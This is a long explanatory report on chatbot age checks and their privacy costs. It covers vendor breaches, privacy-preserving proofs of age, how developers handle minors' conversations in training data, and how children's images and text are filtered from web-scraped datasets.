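An age check through a bank needs no photograph, but the bank learns that the customer asked for proof of age and, depending on the design, which service wanted it. This disclosure matters more to someone visiting a pornography site than to someone opening a chatbot account.

| Check | What the user provides | Who holds it | Stated deletion | What the service receives |
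|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's age prediction | Nothing extra | OpenAI | No period on its help page | A prediction, which can change |
| ChatGPT's age verification | Selfie, document or both | Persona | Within 7 days | Birth date or estimated age |
| Claude's age check | Selfie, document or proof from Yoti's app | Yoti | Once the age is checked | Pass or fail |
| Claude's identity check | Document, sometimes a selfie | Persona, under Anthropic's rules | No period given | Access to the records when needed |
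| Bank login | Consent, in the bank's app | The bank, which had the birth date already | The bank's own rules | "Over 18: yes" |

The same vendor may keep data for different lengths of time on different services. Persona told the security firm Malwarebytes that its customers control how it handles and deletes data, according to the firm's *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). So a user who has read that Persona deletes ChatGPT users' documents within a week can't assume it does the same for another service.

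### What has leaked

The failure most relevant to chatbots happened in an appeals process. In September 2025, attackers reached customer-support records of the chat platform Discord. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reports that they may have seen the government ID photos of about 70,000 users, which a contractor had used to review appeals about age. The attackers could also have taken names, email addresses, IP addresses and messages to support staff, but not passwords or full card numbers.

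The size of the theft and the blame for it are in dispute. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers claimed to have stolen more than two million ID photos, about thirty times Discord's figure. Discord named the contractor as 5CA. According to Proton, a privacy software firm, 5CA denied on 14 October that it had handled government IDs for Discord or been hacked, but acknowledged that human error might have played a part.

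Discord later said in its *Age Assurance Update FAQ* that its age-check vendors were not involved in the incident and that it no longer works with the contractor. That is a fair defence of the vendors, but it also shows that the risk was in the appeals users sent to customer support. Users who passed an automatic check at once had no reason to send a document. Those who did were contesting a decision about their age, so wrongly restricted adults probably bore much of the harm. Biometric Update called the case over-retention, because no age-assurance law requires companies to store ID images.

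A year later, on 1 September 2026, the journalist Brian Krebs reported a much larger leak, in which a dark-web service was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Krebs searched for the licences of consenting friends and relatives. All nine people whose licences he found had travelled on or close to the dates stamped on the images. Several had rented cars from Hertz, and another researcher had shown his licence at a cannabis dispensary. Both businesses were listed customers of IDScan.net, a Louisiana firm that checks identity documents.

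IDScan.net confirmed a breach in a notice dated 4 September but did not state how many people it affected, according to Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*. The notice also instructed search engines not to list it. None of the customers Krebs named is an AI developer, but the case matters to AI developers because a document check for a chatbot also involves a private firm scanning a licence.

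The sellers claimed to have been copying new records for over a year, and the number of licences on offer grew by nearly 400,000 in a day. Prompt deletion gives little protection against an intruder who keeps copying new records. If a vendor checks 20,000 documents a day, it holds 140,000 at any moment if it keeps each for seven days, and about 70 if it deletes them after five minutes. The shorter period reduces what an intruder can copy at one time by a factor of 2,000, but an intruder who copies documents as they arrive for a year gets 7.3 million either way.

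The clients may not control retention either. Caesars Entertainment told Krebs that it had stopped using IDScan.net's product in February 2025 and had not authorised the firm to retain data from its accounts.

The 2026 incident most closely connected to the AI companies involved Persona, which checks ages for OpenAI and identities for Anthropic, and it exposed no personal data. Researchers found nearly 2,500 files of Persona's website code open on a test server (Gioino, 2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, Fortune). *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026), Persona's own account, explains that these "source maps" turn compressed code back into readable code, and that every user's browser already downloads the compressed version. The server had been up for 12 days, and Persona took it down 24 minutes after its security team heard about the researchers'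 post.

The files attracted attention because they listed 269 possible checks, including comparisons with watchlists and searches for news linking a person to terrorism. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that these are options and that a platform checking ages wouldn't need them all. That is plausible, but users can't see which checks a platform has turned on.

Promises to delete personal data can be hard to verify. Discord briefly tried Persona in early 2026 and said its vendors deleted documents quickly, in most cases immediately. But according to an archived version of Discord's help page, Persona could store the information of British users in the trial for up to seven days. Both statements can be true if seven days was a maximum, and Song said Persona deleted the data immediately after each check. Users could not find out how long their documents stayed on the server.

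Spain's data protection authority did check such promises in a case about Yoti's Digital ID app, one of the ways to prove age on Claude. According to Biometric Update, the authority objected that Yoti kept location data for five years, videos from liveness checks for 30 days, and fraudulent documents to train its software. The fines totaled €950,000, which PPC Land broke down as €500,000 for unlawful use of biometric data, €250,000 for excessive retention and €200,000 for invalid consent to research. The decision concerns the app, so it isn't evidence that Yoti keeps the selfies people take for Claude.

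The Age Verification Providers Association, the industry's trade body, warned that the ruling could damage every provider of digital identity in Europe, including the EU's planned identity wallets, according to Biometric Update's *AVPA warns that Spanish regulator’s biometrics decision could tank EU Wallet scheme*. The association has an obvious interest, but the ruling does leave a real difficulty. Biometric Update noted that the regulator never explained how a user who loses her phone could recover her account if the provider had stored nothing to recognise her by.

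### Records kept in case the police ask

Some vendors in Australia were building tools to let the authorities retrace age checks. The Age Assurance Technology Trial attributed this to a lack of guidance, which left vendors guessing what investigators might one day want. It warned that the extra data would be unnecessary and disproportionate and could increase the risk of breaches.

In July 2025 Tea, an American dating-safety app, exposed 72,000 images, including 13,000 selfies and photos of identity documents. PPC Land reported that the company said it had originally stored the data to comply with law enforcement requirements related to cyberbullying. Tea's images came from identity checks, not age checks, but a vendor with a tool for retracing age checks would hold similar material for a similar reason.

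The Australian trial also found that firms which only check ages stated more clearly that they use the data for nothing else. This is one reason to keep the checker separate from the site.

### Designs that collect less

When age estimation runs on the user's phone, the selfie doesn't leave it. The app downloads the model, runs it on the camera's pictures and sends back only the result. Discord uses this method and saves the user's age group to the account. But the service has to trust a result from a phone the user controls, and a technically skilled teenager might alter the app to send "adult" without scanning a face. Because the service has no photo, nobody can later work out why a check went wrong, either.

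When a selfie or document does go to a vendor, immediate deletion limits how long the vendor has it, but some data is usually kept. VRChat, a virtual-reality platform that uses Persona, told its users that it keeps their birth date and a hash of some of the ID data, according to *Data Deletion for Age Verification* on VRChat's feedback board. A hash is a fixed-length code calculated from the data, which nobody can directly turn back into the original. VRChat probably uses it to stop one adult's licence from unlocking many accounts, since the same licence always produces the same code. The hash isn't anonymous, because someone who knew the method and had a stolen copy of the licence could calculate the code and look for it in VRChat's records.

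A yes-or-no token keeps the document away from the service. The vendor checks the user's age and sends a short message, "over 18", with a digital signature that only the vendor could have made. The service checks the signature and never sees a name. The vendor still sees the document, however, and usually knows which service sent the user. If both keep a log of the same session number, anyone who obtains the two logs can match the document to the account.

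Separating the issuer of an age credential from the sites that check it keeps the vendor from seeing which sites people visit. A digital driving licence can work this way, because the phone can show the signed credential to a site without contacting the issuer. But showing a credential with a birth date on it gives every site more information than it needs.

Cryptography can let people prove they are old enough without revealing their birth date. One simple method uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to run forwards and practically impossible to run backwards. Suppose the issuer knows that a woman is 25. It picks a random secret, *s*, applies the function to it 25 times and signs the result, *E*. She receives *s* and the signed *E*. To prove that she is at least 18, her phone applies the function to *s* seven times and sends the result, *P*, along with the signed *E*. The site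 applies the function to *P* another 18 times. Since 7 + 18 = 25, it arrives at *E*, so she must be at least 18. *P* looks like a random number, so the site can't tell how far over 18 she is. A 15-year-old's *E* is only 15 steps from his secret, so to pass he would have to run the function three steps backwards.

This method still lets sites track her, because *E* and its signature are the same every time she uses them. Two sites could compare their records and see that the same person had visited both, and an issuer that had kept a copy of *E* could identify her.

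A zero-knowledge proof closes this gap by keeping the signature on the phone as well. The phone proves that it holds a credential with the issuer's valid signature and that the birth date on it is at least 18 years ago. The site first sends a random number, and the phone uses it to build the proof, so nobody can reuse an old one. Producing a valid proof without a genuine credential is practically impossible. Each proof looks different, so sites can't match them to each other, and the issuer couldn't recognise one even if a site handed it over.

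| Design | What the site still sees | What the checker or issuer still sees |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation on the device | The result | Not the face, but possibly that a check took place |
| Immediate deletion by a vendor | The result, sometimes a birth date | Everything, while the check lasts |
| Signed yes-or-no token | The result and the vendor's name | The person's details and usually the site |
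| Credential on the phone | The result and a signature that works like a serial number | The person's details when it issues the credential |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The result and usually the issuer | The person's details when it issues the credential |

Unlinkable proofs also make lent credentials harder to detect. If no one can tell whether two proofs came from the same credential, one adult could unlock accounts for a whole school class. A partial remedy is for the phone to produce a number that stays the same on one site but differs between sites. The site could then cap the number of accounts per credential, as VRChat presumably does with its hash, without holding any ID data.

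Even a perfect cryptographic proof of age gives a chatbot user less anonymity in practice than in theory, because the site also has her email address, her network address, perhaps her payment card, and whatever she has told it about her life. The main benefit of the proof is that nobody has to make another copy of her licence.

### The European Union's app

The European Commission announced on 15 April 2026 that its age-verification app was ready for deployment (*European age verification app to keep children safe online*, 2026). *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026) explains that users set up the app with a government ID or a similar credential, and platforms then receive a zero-knowledge proof of age. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called the app completely anonymous, according to TechRadar's *The EU’s age verification app has a privacy problem*.

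Researchers reported vulnerabilities in the app within hours, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *When Regulators Build the Age Verification App* (2026). The news site SOFX reported in its headline that the app could be bypassed in two minutes. SOFX also found a notice in the Commission's code repository warning that the app was an early release with weaker security and privacy than the intended final product, and recommending against real-world use. The Commission replied that researchers had tested a "demo version" and that it had fixed the flaw. Paul Moore, a security consultant, and the cryptographer Olivier Blazy insisted that they had tested the latest published code.

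According to the Commission's own notice, the app wasn't ready when von der Leyen announced it. But a flaw in the phone software may let the wrong person use the app without making the proofs leak birth dates. Such a flaw matters more for keeping children out than for privacy. Member states have to adapt the app before citizens can use it, so the national versions will need their own tests. Ireland, France, Germany, Denmark and Spain planned to build it into their digital identity wallets, according to the law firm Matheson.

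Fixing the software would not resolve some experts' doubts. In heise online's *EU age verification app*, Judith Simon of the University of Hamburg said real privacy requires unlinkability, and Tibor Jager of the University of Wuppertal considered the check trivial to bypass with a VPN. Others asked why the EU was building a separate app when its identity wallets were already on the way.

### The objection that checks normalise identification

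One argument privacy advocates make is that the data collected by these checks can be stolen. Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) that nobody can verify age or identity safely, because every method creates records that become a target. Kolas adds that AI models capable of hacking make this worse, and that zero-knowledge proofs don't remove the danger, because somebody still has to check an ID at the start.

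The other argument is that once people are used to showing a document to read a website or talk to a chatbot, companies and governments will find it easier to ask for one in other places. Masnick also complained that what lawmakers call age verification always ends up as identity verification.

Some checks create hardly any new records, which is the best reply to the argument about theft. Nick Heer, a Canadian blogger who opposes identity verification, concedes this in *FBI Probes Service Selling Tens of Millions of Drivers Licenses*. He already logs in to government websites through his bank, and he would trust Interac, Canada's interbank service, to verify him regularly. A bank or licensing authority that vouches for a customer already holds her birth date, so a thief gains little from the check itself, and Masnick's "always" is too strong. Kolas's warning still applies fully when a private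 firm scans a licence to set up the credential. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, read the IDScan.net breach as a reason to adopt digital credentials that reveal less.

Regulators have responded mainly with principles. In February 2025, the European Data Protection Board said that age assurance must be as unintrusive as possible. Vendors and platforms point to contracts and security reviews, as Discord did after its breach. These measures help, but Discord had reviewed its support contractor's security before the breach, or should have, and the photos still leaked.

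None of these replies resolves the argument about habit, and better cryptography may even strengthen it. If proving age is free and reveals nothing else, every website has a reason to ask for proof, and adults without a phone or a document are shut out of more sites. Anthropic already asks some Claude users for identity documents for reasons unrelated to age. Whether such requests spread will depend mostly on rules about who may demand proof and for what, such as Australia's ban on making a government document the only way to prove age on social media.

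## Keeping minors' conversations out of training data

An age check labels an account, for example as "adult" or "under 18". The label determines which version of a chatbot the user gets, and the developer can also use it to choose whose conversations go into training data. A 15-year-old mislabeled as an adult would then get the adult product and have their conversations used for training.

### From a conversation to a dataset

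Suppose this 15-year-old asks for help with a history essay. The company stores the conversation under her account. When its engineers prepare a new training set, they first choose which accounts to draw on. They typically leave out business customers and people who have turned training off, and they may leave out accounts labelled under 18. They then filter the text, for example to remove phone numbers or sexual material, and remove the link between each conversation and its account. The result is a fixed copy, which engineers often use for fine-tuning (adjusting a model that has already learned from a much larger body of text).

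A user's age matters only when engineers choose which accounts to take conversations from. The filters check the text, and once the company has removed the link between conversations and accounts, nobody can look up who wrote them. The company also relies on the age label each account has when the accounts are chosen. If it decides a month later that a user is under 18, it moves her to the teenage version, but her earlier conversations stay in the copy made for training.

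A training opt-out applies only if the user or a parent chooses it, whatever the user's age, and it has exceptions. OpenAI may still train on a whole conversation if a user who has opted out rates one of the replies, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

### What the developers have written

OpenAI trains on teenagers' conversations by default. Its statement to individual users that "we may use your content to train our models" makes no exception for those under 18. When a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the setting that lets OpenAI use the conversations to improve its models is marked "Default: Enabled", according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. A parent can turn the setting off, but the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the parent's control.

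In August 2026, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed the same default as "Off". Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* matches the later version. OpenAI may have changed the setting or corrected a mistake, but parents who relied on the August page should check the setting.

OpenAI's more prominent documents don't mention keeping minors' conversations out of training data. The "Children" part of its *US privacy policy* (2026) deals mainly with children under 13, whose data the company will delete "if appropriate". *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a table comparing adult and teenage accounts, has rows for ads and health data but none for training.

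Anthropic bars under-18s from Claude, so it has no separate training rule for them. Since autumn 2025 it has used consumers' chats to improve Claude if they allow it, and it keeps those chats for five years, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Anthropic disables accounts that show "indicators of minor activity", but its help page on age checks doesn't cover what happens to the chats it has already collected from them. In a version of its *Privacy Policy* from before the 2025 change, Anthropic promised to investigate reports of data from under-18s and to delete it "if appropriate".

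Some conversations can go into training even after a user has opted out. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting* says that conversations flagged by its safety classifiers may still help improve its internal trust and safety models. If these include chats flagged because the user seemed underage, minors' conversations would be used to train the models that detect minors. That would be hard to avoid, since a classifier needs examples of what it is meant to detect.

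*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, provides the best comparison for Google and Meta. It draws on 28 privacy policies and related documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in, and Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 altogether. Meta and Amazon did not explain how they treated teenagers' chats. King and colleagues inferred that both probably trained on them by default, because both let 13-year-olds open accounts (though one of the paper's own tables records the opposite for Amazon). They inferred the same about OpenAI, and the parental-controls page now confirms this, but the inference about Meta remains unconfirmed.

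Character.AI's privacy policy allows it to use data "to train our artificial intelligence/machine learning models", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The clause makes no exception for teenagers, who can use the service from age 13, or from 16 in the European Economic Area and the UK. Character.AI later banned under-18s from open-ended chat, but the ban did not by itself affect their earlier conversations.

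| Developer | Training on under-18s' chats | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (November 2026) | Yes, unless the teenager or a parent opts out | "Default: Enabled" |
| Anthropic (2026) | Under-18s may not use Claude | "if you choose to allow us to", addressed to adults |
| Google (May 2025) | Only if the teenager opts in | Opt-in, in King and colleagues' summary |
| Microsoft (May 2025) | No, if the user is signed in | "We do not train Copilot on data from" these users |
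| Meta (May 2025) | Not stated | None on teenagers' chats |
| Character.AI | No exception in the training clause | "to train our artificial intelligence/machine learning models" |

### What four companion services told the regulator

In October 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required four providers of AI companions (chatbots marketed as friends or partners) to answer questions, including how they trained their models. eSafety published the answers, which cover July to September 2025, in its March 2026 report *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

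Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all fine-tuned models on their users' past conversations, both individually and collectively. Individual fine-tuning tailors replies to the person who wrote the messages. Collective fine-tuning trains a shared model on many people's conversations, so what one child wrote can affect the replies other users get. Chub AI reported doing neither.

The three companies did filter the conversations for harmful content. Character.AI used classifiers to find new child abuse material, self-harm and pornography in the fine-tuning data for all its models. Chai reported removing harmful content "before it enters the training pipeline". Nomi used a classifier for abuse material and self-harm while training its model on human feedback. Chub AI, which fine-tuned more than half of its models on other data, reported checking that data for new abuse material in only 11% of them and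 did not report checking for self-harm or pornography.

None of the answers eSafety published describes a step that excludes minors' conversations from training data. A good filter for harmful content would remove a sexual chat with a 14-year-old, but it would keep the same child's account of her parents' divorce, which may be more private, because that account does no harm to the model.

Character.AI, Chub AI, Nomi and Chai couldn't have excluded minors reliably, because none of them had a robust age check at the time. Character.AI was the most popular with children. About 5% of Australians aged 10 to 17, or roughly 125,000 people, had used it. The companies' filters are hard to assess. Chub AI had no error rates for its tools, Nomi had stopped recording some of its error rates, Chai rated its errors only as high, medium or low, and Character.AI's measurements did not produce an error rate.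 eSafety did not run its own tests to verify the companies' answers.

### How many minors' conversations get through

If a developer excludes every account labelled under 18, the invented service with a 10% base rate still has 10,000 missed minors among 855,000 adults. Those minors hold 1.2% of the remaining accounts, but their share of the text depends on how much they write compared with the adults.

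| Text from each missed minor, compared with an adult | Share of training text if 10% of users are minors | Share if 2% are minors |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| The same | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Twice as much | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Five times as much | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| Ten times as much | 10.5% | 2.1% |

If each adult has 100 conversations a year and 10% of users are minors, the training data would include a million conversations with minors in the second row and five million in the fourth. Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to the truth. Teenagers who use a chatbot for homework and companionship may write far more than an adult who occasionally asks for a recipe. But heavy users give a prediction system more evidence of their age, so the minors it misses may be those who write least.

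Late detection adds to the total. Suppose that 45,000 of the 90,000 minors the check catches had claimed to be adults, and that each spent 60 days in the adult version before the system flagged them. They would have written as much text in that time as about 7,400 people write in a year. If the developer copies the data for training once, at the end of the year, and uses the labels from that date, it excludes all of this text. If it copies the data every week, it will have taken nearly all of this text before the system flags the minors, and minors' share of the training text rises from 1.2% to about 2% (assuming they write as much as adults).

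OpenAI's page on age prediction doesn't cover chats the company collected from an account before moving it to the teenage version. A developer could keep more of these chats out of its training data by holding conversations for a few months before using them, so that it has time to correct the age labels.

A user's current age label can be accurate but wrong for their older conversations. Someone who turned 18 last week is an adult, but wrote two years of stored chats as a minor. To exclude those chats, the developer has to compare the date of each conversation with the user's birth date, which works only if the birth date is true. Age prediction can also move a minor out of the teenage version too early. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* gives teenagers and parents instructions for this case. Other settings stay the same, so a training opt-out should remain in place, but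 the parent can no longer control it.

Appeals add more minors. In the earlier example with one selfie per appeal, 19,000 minors ended up in the adult version, which would be about 2.1% of that pool. But a developer could accept a selfie as enough evidence to restore the adult version and still keep the account out of training.

The stricter threshold that training data allows would also reduce the share of minors in what remains. A setting that missed only 2% of minors but excluded 30% of adults would leave 2,000 minors among 630,000 adults, or 0.3%. A second filter that reads the conversations would cut the original 1.2% to about 0.1% if it made errors at the rates Zhang and colleagues measured on artificial Chinese dialogues, and if those errors were unrelated to the first check's. But the errors would be related, because a minor who writes like an adult is likely to get past both.

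Signed-out conversations have no account label. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky write that OpenAI has yet to demonstrate that it can detect signed-out teenagers. The simplest rule is to exclude all signed-out conversations from training data.

### Children in adults' conversations

Even a perfect age check would let children's words and pictures into the training data, because adults share them too. A teacher might paste 30 pupils' essays into a chatbot for help with marking, or a father might upload a photo of his daughter's rash.

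If 1% of the 855,000 adults in the pool are teachers who each paste in 50 essays a year, the pool gains about 430,000 pieces of children's writing. That is nearly half as many as the million conversations that the missed minors contribute if they write as much as adults.

Developers have different rules for uploads. OpenAI may train on uploaded files, images, audio and video. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training*, the company uses the entire conversation but not raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies it in. An essay that Claude reads through a teacher's connected Drive therefore stays out of the training data, while the same essay pasted into the chat can be included. At the time of King and colleagues' study, Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files and tried to blur faces in images, which would help people who upload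 files or photos more than a teacher who pastes in an essay.

A school can keep its teachers' conversations out of training data by giving them business accounts, which OpenAI excludes from training by default. For everyone else, protection depends on filters that examine the content. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets, but a filter that deletes a pupil's name can leave the rest of a nine-year-old's account of her father's illness intact.

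Meta faces the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it also trains on what people post on its social networks. King and colleagues found that the training data included posts, photos and captions but not private messages. At an Australian Senate inquiry in September 2024, Meta's Melinda Claybaugh said that the company did not use under-18s' accounts, but acknowledged that it would use photos of children that a parent had posted publicly. The company could not say whether it had used data from people who are adults now but were under 18 when they opened their accounts. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train on adults' public posts in the European Union and leave out under-18s' accounts there. That rule excludes a teenager's own posts if Meta has the right age for the account, but it doesn't exclude photos of children that adults post publicly.

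### Why removal after training is hard

Deleting a conversation from a dataset keeps it out of future models but doesn't remove its influence from models already trained on it. Training slightly adjusts a model's parameters, often billions of numbers, in response to each batch of text. One conversation's influence is spread across many of them and mixed with that of other text, so engineers can't simply find it and take it out. A model can reproduce some passages word for word, especially those that appeared many times in its training data. It is much less likely to repeat one pupil's essay question. The risk to that pupil is usually small, but a developer that has promised not to train on children's conversations can't keep that promise by deleting them after training.

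Opt-outs have the same limit. After a user turns off the training setting, Anthropic stops using their stored chats in future training, but the chats remain "in models that have already been trained". OpenAI's opt-out applies to new conversations. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account for training. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* says that people's rights over training data "are limited" and that acting on requests is complex. A parent who finds out about a child's account may therefore get the stored conversations deleted, but that won't change any existing model.

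The certain remedy is to retrain the model without the child's data, which can cost many millions of dollars for the largest models. Retraining is cheaper if the developer used chats only for fine-tuning, because it can restart from a version saved before that stage. Developers can also divide the training data into, say, 20 parts and train a separate model on each, so that removing one person's record means retraining only one model. But if the data includes 10,000 minors the developer missed, spread at random, each part contains about 500 of them, and all 20 models need retraining.

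"Unlearning" methods try to get the same result by adjusting the finished model. In 2024, Maini and colleagues built a benchmark called TOFU to test some of them. They invented 200 authors, trained a model on facts about them, tried to make it forget some of them, and compared it with a model that had never been trained on those authors. None of the standard methods they tried worked well. Later that year, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that forgetting could be partly reversed by accident. With methods designed to keep the model useful, it retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. Rounding its parameters to four bits, a common way to reduce the memory a model needs, raised that to 83%.

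Better methods may since have narrowed this gap, but unlearning also requires a list of which text to unlearn. A developer can compile this list for accounts it has reclassified as belonging to minors, if it has kept the link between accounts and training text, but not for minors it still believes to be adults.

Regulators have nonetheless ordered companies to delete models. King and colleagues counted three companies that the FTC had required to delete both personal data and the algorithms trained on it, none of them a developer of large language models. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected data from children under 13 without parental consent. WW paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms built from it. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over children's Alexa recordings, and the order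 barred it from improving its products with recordings that people had asked it to delete. The European Data Protection Board's December 2024 opinion lists erasing the model among the measures a regulator can impose for unlawful training.

Kurbo marketed itself to children, so WW could tell fairly easily whose data the order covered. The developer of a general chatbot has no list of the minors its age check missed. A regulator could order the developer to delete every model trained on consumer conversations, but that would probably cost far more than any of these earlier orders. An order limited to accounts known to belong to minors would be affordable, but it would leave the missed minors' conversations in the training data.

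## Removing children from scraped images and text

The largest training sets come mostly from the open web, where their makers have no user accounts to check. A chatbot company can look up the account behind a conversation, although the age on it may be false. Makers of web training sets typically start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages, and extract either the text or pairs of images and captions. CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion such pairs, lists each image's web address, caption and technical details such as its size. The caption is usually the "alt text" that describes a picture to people who can't see it. No field gives the age of the person in the picture, and a parent, a school or a newspaper may have posted it.

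Hong, Hutson and colleagues noted in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) that scraping doesn't reveal whether a child or someone else supplied the information. COPPA, however, covers only information collected from the child. A developer therefore has to guess from the website, picture or words whether an entry involves a child.

### Blocked sites and known images

Blocking whole websites takes the least work of any filter, because the developer can drop a site before downloading anything from it. Hong and colleagues' audit of a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million image-text pairs, suggests that blocking sites made for children would achieve little. They looked up a sample of its sites in a directory by the internet company Cloudflare, which labelled about 500 of them "Safe for Kids". Those sites supplied about 13,000 pairs, mostly pictures of toys and cartoons, and a third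 came from a forum for radio-controlled models. Sites that had joined official programmes for complying with COPPA supplied another 315 pairs, of which 14 showed a child's face.

The identifiable children were mostly on ordinary sites, often in news articles and blogs. Hong and colleagues searched captions for words such as "child" and found birth certificates, a child's passport, and a photo of a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the full name and medical condition in the caption. A developer that blocked all news sites and blogs would lose much of its data. Blocking a site also misses copies, since the audit found the same personal documents on several image-hosting sites. A picture from a blocked school website can therefore remain in the data.

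Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by publishing a file called robots.txt. CommonPool draws on web archives from 2014 to 2022, before many sites began using the file to opt out of AI training. The tool for downloading CommonPool's images ignores robots.txt, though it obeys tags attached to individual images.

Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known illegal files. Child-protection organisations such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation keep such lists for child sexual abuse images. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also recognises copies that someone has resized or slightly altered. Either kind lets a developer remove an image without anyone opening it, which matters because viewing or keeping such material can be a crime.

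Hash matching checks images against a list of known abuse images, so it misses abuse images that nobody has reported and ordinary photos of children, such as birthday pictures. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) sensibly argues for screening out children's images before training, but it gives hash matching as an example of how to detect them.

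### Faces and captions

To find ordinary photos of children, a developer can run software that locates faces and then estimates each person's age. Age estimation has the errors already described for selfies, and web photos are often of lower quality. Face detection also misses many people. CommonPool's makers used a face detector so that their download tool could blur faces, and *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, acknowledged that the detector could fail.

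Hong and colleagues measured how often CommonPool's face detector missed faces by running Amazon's detector on 100,000 random images. They then looked by hand at the 1,445 images in which Amazon's detector found a face and CommonPool's found none. Of these, 854 contained a real human face, and 48 of those clearly showed a child under 13. The missed faces tended to be smaller and darker than those CommonPool's detector caught, and Amazon's software estimated that they were younger. Its age estimates are unreliable, but if the pattern is real, a filter that starts with face detection will miss children more often than adults.

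A face filter also can't judge a child who is facing away from the camera. Captions help with some of these pictures. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 ways of detecting children from the picture, the caption or both. It counted anyone under 18 as a child, including people in drawings and people only partly in view. The main test used 10,000 image-caption pairs showing people, taken from *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025). Annotators had agreed that 1,675 of these showed a child.

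| Method | Child images caught | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Child" or "children" in the caption | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Any of 211 words for children | 39.5% | 3.6% |
| Any of 556 words for children | 46.0% | 6.7% |
| Language model reading the caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Vision-language model looking at the picture | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Picture, caption and 556 words combined | 93.9% | 35.0% |

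Captions rarely contain the obvious word, as the first row shows. Longer lists catch more children but also more adults, since "babe", "lad" and "junior" can describe either. The combined method flags a third of the pictures without children, partly because it matches listed words inside longer ones, such as "brat" in "celebration". Both word lists are in English, so they would catch far fewer children in captions written in other languages.

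On a second set of 2,000 face pictures, the best method reached 92.4%. *Neglected Risks* (2025) proposes using a vision-language model to find and remove children's images. According to Creţu and colleagues, it reported catching 99.0%, but it tested only child images whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family", and it didn't count drawings. They suspected this made the task too easy.

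Searching captions for names is less useful, because a name doesn't reveal an age. Hong and colleagues' detection tool flagged names in 1.3 million of their 12.8 million captions, including many false alarms such as "Peter Pan". Dropping every caption that contains a name would remove politicians and athletes along with the children. Image files can also contain personal details, which a caption search would miss. In a sample of images with location data attached, Hong and colleagues found that 28.6% gave precise coordinates, and about 6% of those also contained a full name.

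### Filters for text

People who build text datasets usually select sources, identify the language, drop low-quality pages, apply blocklists or safety classifiers, and delete duplicates, according to *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026). None of these steps identifies children's writing. A safety classifier, like the companion apps' filters, is not designed to remove a 12-year-old's post about being lonely at school.

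Software can delete personal details well when they have a fixed form, as email addresses do. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) audited the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a public collection of web text in many languages. Placeholders had replaced personal details in 3.74% of the sampled documents, and 0.009% still contained a real email address. But a sentence like "my mum is back in hospital" has no fixed form, and in a small town it may be enough to identify the child who wrote it.

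A developer could train a classifier to guess whether a minor wrote each document. As an invented example, suppose that minors wrote 2% of a billion documents and that the classifier matches Zhang and colleagues' system, which caught 90% of minors and wrongly flagged 6% of adults in artificial conversations. It would remove 18 million documents by minors and nearly 59 million by adults, and leave 2 million by minors. Real results would probably be worse, because forum posts are often shorter than conversations. The classifier would also keep what adults write about children, such as a mother's blog about her son's illness.

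### What a 95% filter leaves behind

Suppose a dataset has a billion images, 5% of which show children, all with their faces visible. A filter that catches 95% of the children's faces would remove 47.5 million of these images and leave 2.5 million images of children in the dataset.

| Share of child images caught | Child images left, out of 50 million |
|---|---|
| 87% | 6,500,000 |
| 94% | 3,000,000 |
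| 95% | 2,500,000 |
| 99% | 500,000 |
| 99.9% | 50,000 |

Real photos without a visible face would add to these numbers. If the 95% filter also wrongly flagged one in ten of the other images, the developer would discard 95 million images without children, twice as many as it correctly removed.

A second filter with the same catch rate would cut the 2.5 million missed images to 125,000 only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's. The two are likely to miss many of the same images, because a small, dark face in the background is difficult for any software to detect. A developer that truthfully says it filters out images of children may therefore still train on millions of them.

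### The audits of LAION-5B

Researchers found children in training data well before image generators became popular. *Large image datasets* (2020) reported infants and children in 30 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition. These included unsurprising categories such as "crib" and "bib", but also "screwdriver" and "computer keyboard".

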